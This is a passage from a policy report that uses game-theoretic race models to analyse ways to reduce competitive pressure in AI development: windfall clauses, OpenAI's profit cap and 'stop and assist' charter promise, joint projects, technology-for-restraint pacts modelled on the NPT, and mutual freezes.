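The discussion so far has assumed that the winner and the loser value the donations equally. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that they would not if the winning company's chief executive decided where the money went. Most executives own a small part of their company, and investors own the rest. A clause that takes half the profits from investors and lets the executive direct them to charity may make winning more attractive to the executive.

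Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of the company has 10% of the profits to spend on themselves. With a 50% clause, they have 5% to spend on themselves and control over where another 50% is donated. They are better off with the clause if they value directing a dollar of donations at more than ten cents of their own money. Larks thinks many technology executives would value it far more highly, because they have strong political interests that charitable spending can serve.

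Rivals might hate the winner's causes, in which case a pledge to donate could make the race more dangerous. In the worked case, if the winner values donations as much as money it keeps and the loser's donation enmity is 0.8, the 68% pledge would reduce safety from 0.40 with no clause to 0.28.

A commenter on the post pointed out that all three arrangements O'Keefe and colleagues sketched would place the money outside the company. Larks replied that he knew of no company that had set up such a legally binding trust, and that management would have a lot of influence over the design of one. He also doubted that boards would do much to check management, because founders often control them. He proposes that all firms name the same beneficiaries in advance, such as every person in the world in equal shares. This fits the model well, since a rival has the least reason to fear a clause when the money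 goes to the same place whoever wins.

### Investors and taxes

A clause might also push investors towards companies that have not signed, because investors in those that have would give up part of their return in the outcome that would make them richest. The more responsible developers could then fall behind for lack of money. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and suggest paying the donations in shares and letting new investors buy a class of stock with a prior claim on windfall profits.

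Exempting newly issued shares from the clause protects new investors by shrinking the pledge. If a company with 80 shares covered by the clause later issued 720 exempt ones, a 50% pledge would apply to only 5% of its profits. Waiting until every competitor has signed avoids this problem, but it lets any one of them block the pledge.

In the model, a leader can gain by signing alone, as long as its lead doesn't shrink much. In the worked case, a 68% pledge by the leader raises safety to 0.55 and its own payoff from 0.40 to 0.44, because the laggard has less to fear from losing. But if departing investors cut its lead from 0.2 to below about 0.18, the leader would have done better not to sign. Below about 0.15, the race would also be more dangerous than before the pledge.

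Other critics object that the clause would discourage investment because it is in effect a tax on profits. An investment that returns 20% before tax returns 15% after a 25% corporate tax, and only 5% if half the pre-tax profit is also owed under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that windfall profits are too unlikely to affect most decisions today, and that faster innovation is not always good when the public bears the risks. Weaker incentives to invest may even help slow a race, as long as they apply to every competitor.

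If the clause resembles a tax, governments could levy one instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax may be more legitimate and harder to avoid, but they consider a voluntary promise easier to obtain and its proceeds easier to spend across borders. A company could face both, and Larks points out that because the clause applies to profits before tax, a high tax and a large pledge could together take more than 100%. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, suggests releasing signatories from their obligations if the combined burden became unreasonable.

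### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

The most prominent actual limit on AI profits was OpenAI's. When the company created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, so an investor who had put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap was to go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. O'Keefe and colleagues cite this as a precedent for the Windfall Clause.

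The cap lasted six years. In May 2025 Sam Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AI project seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors. OpenAI removed it that October by turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, which OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and it kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

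Altman's reasoning is the opposite of the reasoning behind the model. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from sharing the prize when they have many competitors, but they assume that all the firms make the pledge together. OpenAI, by contrast, had limited its investors' returns while competing for money with companies that had not. Its experience supports the objection about investors and shows that a company can renegotiate a promise long before it comes due.

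The foundation's stake limits extreme profits less than the cap did. It gives the foundation about a quarter of each dollar of shareholder gains, while the cap would eventually have given it everything above the limit. In the worked case, a 26% pledge by both firms would raise safety only from 0.40 to 0.50. The stake has one advantage over a promised donation, which is that the foundation already owns the shares and does not have to rely on a future winner to hand them over.

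Public funds would apply the same idea to a whole country. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of possible responses to AI's economic effects that included national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI companies. O'Keefe and colleagues had discussed a similar fund, which would pay dividends to the public and give it a say in how the companies were run. They noted that buying large stakes would be expensive and that directors might resist. A government could overcome that resistance and compel companies in its own country to pay. But a fund that benefited only that country's citizens would do little to reassure a rival state, which would receive none of the money if it lost the race.

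## What happens if a project that is behind stops and joins the leader?

A windfall clause is meant to make losing the race less painful, but it keeps every company competing. A company that is behind could instead drop out and help the leader finish safely. OpenAI promised to do this in its charter, a statement of principles first published in April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that late-stage development would become a race without time for adequate precautions.

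### What the promise leaves open

The charter names nobody to judge whether a project is value-aligned and safety-conscious, which leaves the decision to OpenAI. If OpenAI answered yes, it would have to give up its own attempt to build AGI, so it has a strong reason to find fault with a rival. Even an honest judge might find the decision difficult. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the state accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already said that it was strengthening its controls. Another company that had made the same promise as OpenAI's charter would now have to decide whether OpenAI counts as safety-conscious.

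The conditions still serve a purpose. Without them, OpenAI would have promised to help whoever happened to be ahead, however careless or hostile.

The promise's only numerical threshold is an example of a typical trigger, which "might be" a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. The charter doesn't specify whose forecast counts or what evidence it should rest on. A company that believes it is ahead has no reason to think the promise applies to it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that Altman expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If two companies made the promise and each thought itself ahead, neither would stop.

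OpenAI left everything else to "case-by-case agreements". The negotiators would have to settle whether assistance means lending researchers, handing over computing power or sharing models. They would also have to decide what OpenAI's investors would get in return and whether OpenAI would have any say over the leader's precautions. They might have less than two years to agree on all this. The leader has promised nothing and could refuse the help.

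### Is the promise still in force?

OpenAI has kept the promise on its website but has said little about whether it would act on it.

In October 2025 the company agreed terms with California's attorney general, who then did not oppose its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the for-profit company to publish the charter, and describes the charter as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain read this as a duty to adopt those principles, and lists the assist promise among the commitments that survived the restructuring.

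The memorandum's wording supports a weaker reading. It requires the charter to be published but does not explicitly require any particular promise in it to be carried out. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, such as a new mission for the company, but editing the charter is not one of them. The memorandum also refers to the charter "as published" at a web address, which leaves open whether OpenAI could rewrite the page and still comply.

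In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that did not mention the promise. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. That goes further than the evidence, because the promise was still on the charter page in August, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September. The group asked OpenAI to confirm in its next annual report that it remained committed, and to describe how it had prepared.

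The new principles still mention cooperation, but more vaguely. Desmarais reports that OpenAI expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could include helping a rival, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with one. OpenAI also says in *Our Principles* that it will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. But readers who compare the two documents still cannot tell whether OpenAI dropped the old promise or merely left it out.

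More recent statements suggest less willingness to stand aside. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. A company that believes this could still make way for a better-placed rival, but it would need a strong reason.

### A second trigger that was hard to define

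OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft also depended on the arrival of AGI, and the two companies spent years changing how they would recognize it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI existed, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it.

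The charter's definition was too loose to settle such a dispute. A 2023 agreement defined AGI as the point when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That threshold can be measured, but it measures commercial success. A system could become dangerous long before it could earn $100 billion, and a popular product might earn that much without outperforming people at most work.

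In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Six months later they stopped tying the terms of their agreement to AGI. Microsoft's license now runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

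Fixed dates solved the problem for Microsoft, but they can't solve it for the assist promise, because nobody knows in advance when a rival will come close. An independent panel might work better, because the company that has to make the sacrifice would no longer be the judge, but the panel would need access to the rival's confidential research. Its job would also be harder than that of Microsoft's panel, because it would have to predict AGI up to two years ahead instead of only recognizing it after OpenAI claimed to have built it.

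### Which rival has to stop?

The safety race model, in which the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, can be used to estimate what stopping would achieve. With enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, cutting the field from five firms to two lowers the risk of disaster from about 45% to 23%. These figures are the author's own calculations, using Bova and colleagues' formula.

That comparison assumes that the firms that leave are a random selection. The effect depends heavily on which ones they are:

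| Which of the five firms stop | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| The last three | 45% |
| Three at random | 23% |
| Only the second | 14% |
| The second and the third | 3% |

Only the closest rival forces the leader to cut precautions, so the leader would be no more careful if three distant laggards closed their laboratories. The second-place firm can remove most of the danger by stopping, even if no other firm does. A promise to stop and assist the leader is therefore most valuable from the company most likely to overtake it, which also has the most to give up.

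Suppose three firms have capabilities of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.05, so the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second and 0.45 ahead of the third. Enmity is again 0.5. The payoffs account for the chance of disaster.

| | Winner's safety | Leader's payoff | Second firm's payoff | Third firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The second firm stops for good | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
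| The second firm stops, then returns and wins | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

If the second firm stops for good, the leader only has to stay ahead of the third. The leader raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.9, and the second firm's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.45 even though it gets no share of the prize. The third firm gains just as much without doing anything. If the second and third firms had been level, the race would have become safer only if both had stopped.

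In the model, the second firm knows it will lose, so it gives up nothing by stopping. A real company would hope to win. But even if the second firm were certain to win this race at a safety level of 0.4, its expected payoff would be only 0.4, less than the 0.45 it gets by letting a careful leader win.

This result depends on enmity being moderate. If enmity were 0.8, the leader's safety would rise only from 0.25 to about 0.56, and the second firm would value a safe win by the leader at only 0.2. The second firm would prefer to stop only if it thought its chance of winning was below about 31%. This supports OpenAI's decision to limit its promise to value-aligned projects, since a company loses much less when the winner shares its aims.

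### Why a bare promise fails

The last row of the table shows why the second firm might break its promise. Once the leader raises its safety level to 0.9, its score falls to 0.6. The second firm still has a capability of 1.3, so it can re-enter with safety just below 0.7 and win. Its payoff would be almost 0.7, compared with 0.45 for keeping its word. The leader would get about 0.35, less than the 0.4 it would have had if it had not trusted the promise.

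A leader that expects the second firm to return will not add precautions. The second firm gains by returning whenever the leader's safety is above 0.4, the level the leader would choose if all three firms were racing. A promise to stop that the second firm can freely take back therefore changes nothing. The leader might be able to cut its precautions again after its rival returned, but only if it noticed in time.

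The second firm can solve this by giving up some of its ability to race. If it scrapped 0.25 of its capability, it would be no stronger than the third firm, and the leader could safely move to 0.9. Transferring capability to the leader works better, because it both weakens the second firm and strengthens the leader. If staff and computing power were worth as much to the leader as to the second firm, a transfer of 0.15 would raise the leader to 1.65 and lower the second firm to 1.15. The lead would then be 0.5, enough for complete safety. The second firm's payoff would be 0.5, so it would gain by handing over about 12% of its capability.

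The second firm could also do this in stages. Each transfer of 0.05 raises the leader's safety by 0.2 and the second firm's payoff by 0.1. Nobody has to trust a promise at any stage, because the second firm is still free to race but has less to race with.

Some transfers are easier to undo than others. If the second firm moves a chip to the leader's data center, it loses that computing power unless it can rent or buy a replacement. Researchers can resign and go back. Sharing code or models helps the leader but leaves the second firm with its own copy, so it widens the lead by only half as much as giving them up would. Joining forces may also help the leader reach AGI sooner, leaving less time to study the risks. The model doesn't account for this drawback.

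OpenAI could not make such a transfer quickly or cleanly. Under the memorandum with California, a sale of material assets would need written approval from its nonprofit parent, and a change of control would need 21 days' notice to the attorney general. One provision might help, because it lets the company's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If they treated the decision to assist a rival as a safety issue, they could not weigh investors' losses against it. But Microsoft, another competitor, would still have its license to OpenAI's models and products.

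A believable promise could also make the early race more intense. In the example, the leader is 0.2 better off than the second firm when everyone races, and 0.45 better off when the second firm stops. If companies expected their rivals to stand aside for whoever came close first, each would gain more by being that company. Sharing the results of a joint project would reduce this incentive.

### Sharing ownership and the right to leave

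Suppose the first two firms merge their projects and split the prize equally. A half share is worth 0.75 if we value it midway between a safe win (1) and a safe defeat (0.5). With safety at 0.9, each partner expects 0.675, which is much more than in the original race.

Either partner could still gain by leaving with everything it brought, if the other did not react in time. The second firm could get almost 0.7 by racing alone, and the leader could get 0.9 by keeping the whole prize. A share of about 56% or more would persuade the second firm to stay, but giving it any share leaves the leader with less than it could get by leaving, so no division of the prize can keep both partners from leaving. Restrictions on leaving therefore matter more than the exact shares, and the partners have to agree on them before either gains control of the finished system.

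The partners may also want to keep others out. If the third firm joined on equal terms, nobody would be left to race against, so safety would rise to 1 and the remaining 10% risk of disaster would disappear. But each firm's expected payoff would be only about 0.667, slightly less than the two original partners had before. To remove the remaining risk, they would have to accept that small loss or offer the third firm less than an equal share.

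### Three designs for a joint project

Governments have pooled expensive technology before, and two of those projects offer different models for AI. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, belongs to its member states, which pay according to national income, have one vote each and publish the results. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, was closer to a business. Its members' investments determined their profits and votes, and the American member began with about 61% of the shares. A third possibility is a single multinational developer, the only organization that member states would allow to build the most advanced AI.

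The comparison below is the author's assessment of how each design might work for AI.

| | CERN-like laboratory | Intelsat-like consortium | Single multinational developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Equal votes, with results open to everyone | Profits and votes follow investment | A treaty divides control and benefits |
| Leaving | Easy, because members keep their own programs | Costly if members depend on the shared system | Leaving means restarting a banned program |
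| Security | Weak if the laboratory publishes its methods | Depends on how many members can see the technology | One organization to guard, but one theft could expose everything |
| Concentration of power | Low | Favors the largest investors | Very high |

A CERN-like laboratory would do little to slow a race unless its members closed their own projects. Physicists at national laboratories kept working after CERN opened, and AI companies might do the same. In the model, adding a sixth firm as capable on average as the other five would raise the risk of disaster from 45% to about 50%. Publishing the laboratory's methods could add to the danger by helping laggards catch up. The design suits safety research better, because safety discoveries are useful to every developer and the laboratory could share them without giving any one developer a lead.

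An Intelsat-like consortium would offer a leader more. A company or state that contributed most of the technology could keep the largest share, while the others would receive a guaranteed part of the profits and some say in decisions. To discourage departures, the consortium could own the computing power and the models, so a member that left would get its money back but not the means to race. The leader might still dominate the project. Intelsat's members later limited such dominance by capping any one member's votes at 40%. Companies that formed their own consortium would also have to comply with competition law.

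A single developer comes closest to removing the race, because no lawful rival could get ahead by taking fewer precautions. It also requires the most from its member states, which would have to close or hand over their leading projects, ban new ones at home and find some way to detect secret projects abroad. If a large state stayed out, the developer would be back in a race and would need its members to agree before it could respond.

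It would also hold more power than any company or state does now. OpenAI promises in its charter both to join a leading project and to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and these promises can conflict. The safety race model cannot resolve this conflict because it counts every safe win as a success, whether the winner then shares control or uses it against everyone else. Members would need protection against that misuse of control too, such as a rule that the developer could not deploy a new system without the consent of a large majority.

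## Can a leader trade technology for a rival's restraint?

A joint project requires the leader to give up some control. The leader could instead keep its own project and share knowledge with its rival in exchange for the rival staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact of this kind between two states. The laggard stops its research, and in return the leader passes on older discoveries while working on new ones. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

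*The IAEA Solution* is a preliminary draft from July 2022 and carries a request not to cite it without permission. GovAI's public page for the paper lists no journal version, so the results may never have been peer reviewed. This report's own calculations below follow the draft's rules and do reproduce its main example.

### How the pact works

Each state starts with a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader has more of them. Each period then has four steps:

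1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery. It also has a fixed chance of causing an accident, which hurts both states equally.
3. Both states learn whether either has reached transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race.
4. The state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries transformative AI will take. Each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being the last one needed. In every period after that last discovery, the winner collects a prize and the loser suffers a loss.

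Basic discoveries also bring benefits along the way. If only the leader has a discovery, it gets the whole benefit. If both states have it, they split the benefit equally, so the leader loses half the benefit by sharing.

Under the pact, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. It keeps the final discovery, which produces transformative AI. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard does any research, both states race from then on. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without doing research, and because the leader has already tested it, using it causes no accidents. The leader is certain to win and risks only its own accidents.

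### How large a gap allows a deal?

In the model, a large enough lead reliably ends the race only when basic discoveries are worth little.

In Stafford and Trager's worked case, the discount factor is 0.95, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and each frontier discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative. Each period, a basic discovery is worth 0.9, winning is worth 1, and losing is worth −4. Each state that does research causes accidents that reduce both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a period. The last two columns below show how much each state gains by keeping the pact rather than breaking it, in units of one period's research cost.

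| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the pact | Leader's gain from keeping the pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.3 |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 12% | +7.8 | −1.3 |

The trade works only when the gap between the leader and the laggard is two. At a gap of one, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up. At three or more, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries to itself, because it gains 0.45 a period until the race ends by withholding one and loses only 0.25 a period to accidents caused by the laggard's return to research. The leader keeps sharing only if it also seriously fears being overtaken.

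The value of basic discoveries determines which gaps work. With the other inputs unchanged, the results are:

| Benefit of a basic discovery, per period | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | A laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal |
| 0.33 to 0.5 | A deal works at any gap that is large enough |
| 0.5 to 1.03 | A deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large |
| Above 1.03 | No gap supports a deal |

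Stafford and Trager call the pattern in the first two rows the Hopeless Laggard effect and the pattern in the third row the Goldilocks effect. The 0.33 is the approximate per-period benefit at which research breaks even for a laggard with no hope of winning. Half the benefit of a discovery, received in every later period, is worth 9.5 times the per-period benefit today. A period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, so it is worth 3.8 times the per-period benefit, and it costs 1.25, including the laggard's own accidents. At 0.5, half the benefit equals the 0.25 cost of the laggard's accidents.

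The Goldilocks effect also requires high stakes. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer one because it no longer feared a race. Raising the penalty to 8 moved the only workable gap from two to three. A pact could therefore collapse because one government changed its mind about how bad losing would be, even if neither side had made progress.

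A pact would do little to delay transformative AI, because the leader does most of the frontier work either way. In the worked case with a gap of two, transformative AI arrives after 25 periods on average under the pact and after about 23.5 in a race. The pact's main benefit is to almost halve the expected number of accidents. Stafford and Trager also expect a leader with no competitor to feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, but their model doesn't include spending on safety.

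### Why not just pay the laggard?

If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If it paid in regular installments instead, the gap would grow while the laggard sat idle, and the laggard might eventually fall so far behind that it would not return to the race even if the payments stopped. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying. Expecting this, the laggard would start racing before the gap got that wide, so the deal would unravel in the same way as an agreement with a known end date.

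Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap between the leader and the laggard never grows. The laggard can resume racing as easily after twenty periods as it could at the start, so the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing.

Stafford and Trager find that when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off, a leader can secure a laggard's restraint by sharing knowledge but not by making payments. If discoveries come slowly, even a leader one discovery away from ending the payments may continue them long enough that the laggard is content to wait.

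Cash sometimes works better than sharing knowledge, which fails when the laggard is hopelessly far behind. In the worked case, such a laggard still gains about 2.2 a period from research, which lowers the leader's payoff by about 3.7 a period through lost benefits and extra accidents. Paying the laggard 3 a period to stop would leave both better off. The leader has a reason to keep paying because the laggard would always return to research if the payments stopped.

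### What if one side cheats in secret?

In the basic model, each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption for one side at a time.

In the first version, the laggard can do research in secret. It can't use what it discovers without revealing that it cheated, and an accident would also expose it. If the research goes badly, the laggard still receives the leader's knowledge and falls no further behind. For some inputs this makes cheating worthwhile, so the leader expects it and refuses to share. For others the laggard stays honest even though nobody is checking, for example because transformative AI is far away or accidents would be very harmful.

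In the second version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard can't demand one old discovery for each new one. Instead, the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule. This can work if discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable, and each has a low chance of being transformative. But bad luck can end the deal. If research has a 40% chance of success each period and a transfer is due every three periods, an honest leader has a 22% chance of making no discovery between transfers. If this happens enough times, the leader has nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell whether it is unlucky or cheating.

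Stafford and Trager argue that hidden discoveries matter less than they seem to, because a leader probably can't turn a discovery into a product without revealing it. This argument is weaker when a company can use an unreleased model for its own research. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay between building a system and deploying it makes cheating on an agreement more attractive.

A real pact would also need some way to measure knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Leaks would complicate either plan. Gan assumes that some of the leader's knowledge reaches the laggard without any agreement, which would leave the leader with less to trade.

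### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get access to civilian nuclear technology in return.

The United States and the Soviet Union added the offer of peaceful technology to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during negotiations. By the end of 1966 they had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology to states that didn't have it. Other countries, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The superpowers revised the draft, and the version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for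 peaceful uses.

Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. The superpowers offered civilian help because some countries were close to getting the bomb, and most countries accepted because they were not too close. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The treaty isn't the only reason, since many countries also had security guarantees from a nuclear ally.

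Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping every state that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it shared nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever the United States intended, other countries would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of help with civilian nuclear technology.

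A more serious objection is that civilian help spreads the ability to build weapons. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Matthew Kroenig, Matthew Fuhrmann and others that found that states receiving such help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons program. Neither finding is conclusive, because governments that want a bomb have an extra reason to ask for reactors, and governments that don't want one have less to lose by signing. Suppliers took the danger seriously, and after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most of the major ones began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements.

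The objection is harder to answer for AI. A power reactor and a bomb are at least different objects, whereas in Stafford and Trager's model each discovery the leader shares takes the laggard one step closer to transformative AI. The leader can't avoid this by sharing only harmless knowledge, because the pact is self-enforcing only if the laggard remains able to race. The NPT's nuclear powers also already had the bomb when they made their offer, while an AI leader would be helping a possible competitor before winning the race.

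### How companies license technology to rivals

Companies have reasons to make similar trades. *Deterrence by market sharing* (Gallini, 1984) showed that an established company may license its technology to a rival so that the rival has less reason to invent something better. The company gives up some of its market to protect itself from a stronger competitor later.

Such deals are more likely for small advances. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, found that equally efficient companies tend to license minor innovations to each other but that nobody licenses major ones. Similarly, the leader in Stafford and Trager's pact shares basic discoveries but keeps the transformative one.

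A license can also intensify a race. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models two companies that must each complete two stages of research to win a patent. The leader works harder than the laggard, and if the laggard catches up, both work harder still. Licensing the first-stage result lets the laggard catch up immediately and can keep it from dropping out. Both companies may still profit from the deal because it saves duplicate work. A license meant to slow the race therefore has to come with a promise to stop.

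*Licensing interim R&D knowledge* (Spiegel, 2008) finds that the leader in a three-company contest often does better by selling what it knows to one or both laggards, partly because the buyers may succeed where the leader fails. That added chance of success benefits a company that wants the technology to exist but works against a government that wants more time to prepare for it.

The best time for a deal depends on how profits will be divided after the race. Erkal and Minehart (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, study licenses for intermediate steps in a long project. If both companies can earn good profits after finishing, their incentive to share falls as they near the end. If the winner would take nearly everything, a laggard tends to quit, and the incentive to share may be weakest at the start. AI developers who expect to share the market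 should therefore make a deal early, but those who expect a single winner may find a deal hardest to reach at that stage.

Erkal and Minehart assume that courts can see each company's progress and enforce the license, whereas the states in Stafford and Trager's model rely on the threat of a renewed race. Companies could use contracts but might face an antitrust case if they paid a competitor to stop research.

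A grant-back clause, which requires the company that receives a technology to hand any improvements back to the supplier, could make a leader more willing to share. Choi examines how such clauses can ease the supplier's fear of creating a future competitor. He also considers the antitrust objection that they give the recipient less reason to do research, though that effect would be an advantage in a pact meant to slow a race.

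### Sharing the benefits of AI

Recent proposals would offer many countries a share of AI's benefits, sometimes in return for joining an agreement. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to them. In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three approaches: sharing resources, access to AI systems, or profits.

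If the leader changes its mind, a country that has received chips or training for its researchers keeps them and could use them to race, while a country that rents access to the leader's models can lose it overnight. Access and profits are therefore closer to cash in Stafford and Trager's model. They are safer for the leader to give, but they do less to assure the laggard that the leader will keep giving.

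*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this as an open problem, asking what recourse other states would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke an agreement. It also notes that AI would produce benefits to share even if its capabilities stopped advancing. The leader could therefore offer something valuable in a pact without first building a more dangerous system. But *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) notes that markets can also spread AI's benefits. A government has little reason to give up its own program for services it could buy.

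*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposed treaties that combine safety rules with benefit sharing, and notes that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict frontier research but permit safe, specialized AI such as self-driving cars. This resembles the civilian side of the NPT, except that the leader would have to stop too. Permission alone doesn't give a laggard the knowledge to build specialized AI, so its main reward would be the leader's restraint.

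Safety research may be the easiest knowledge to trade, because a leader also benefits when its rival has fewer accidents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that joint work on safety might succeed even if more ambitious schemes fail, and recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums as a first step. It warns that proposals for an international agency or monopoly face some of the obstacles that have long troubled plans for international control of atomic energy.

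Even cooperating with a rival on safety research can be risky. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines the risk that cooperation will advance capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states racing to deploy risky technology. In the model, when rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. Help that closed the gap could therefore lead the laggard to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

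## Who gains more from restraint, the leader or the laggard?

A pact that trades technology for restraint works best when the laggard is moderately far behind. The gap between the two sides also makes it hard to agree on a freeze, in which both stop. A freeze preserves the gap, which suits the leader better than the laggard, but a leader that expects to win outright may not want one either.

### Why the two sides want different terms

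The two states had equal shares of control in the pause-or-advance game, but Gan also considers unequal splits. If the leader would hold 60% of control whether both states froze or both raced, freezing is worth 1.62 more than racing to the leader and 1.38 more to the laggard. The leader is also less tempted to cheat. A successful breakout brings either state full control, so the laggard, which starts with less, gains 1.06 from it, while the leader gains only 0.34.

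Both states prefer this freeze to a race. Either might refuse if it expected to win a larger share of control by racing, but with Gan's 40% chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race, a larger share is rarely reason enough. A laggard that expected to win half of control by racing would still accept a freeze that left it with 9%, and a leader would accept half even if it were certain to win everything.

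The answer changes if both states put the risk from a race at 20%. The laggard would then reject any freeze that gave it less than a quarter of control, and a leader offered half would refuse if it expected to win more than 78% by racing. Disputes over terms are therefore most likely to block an agreement when neither side is very afraid of the race.

### How long can a leader stop before the laggard catches up?

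A leader could also stop without an agreement, as long as it restarted in time. To estimate how long it has, Gan divides the laggard's progress into two parts. One is the laggard's own research, which closes a fixed amount of the gap each month. The other is diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas to the laggard, which closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. Once the leader stops, the laggard has less and less to learn from it. The time the laggard needs to draw level is

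**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ**

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the laggard's own research when the leader stops.

A laggard six months behind would catch up in six months if it kept moving at the same speed. Gan instead uses a figure of 12 months, taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the formula, this means that diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month and initially supplies 80% of the laggard's progress. The pause then unfolds like this:

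| Months since the leader stopped | Gap remaining | Laggard's progress that month, as a share of the original gap | Part of that progress due to the leader's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 59% | 11.2% | 70% |
| 6 | 31% | 7.5% | 55% |
| 9 | 12% | 5.0% | 33% |
| 12 | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |

In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, the initial share is 81%. The 12 months is a judgment, not a measurement, and 81% is the share needed to produce it. A laggard that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

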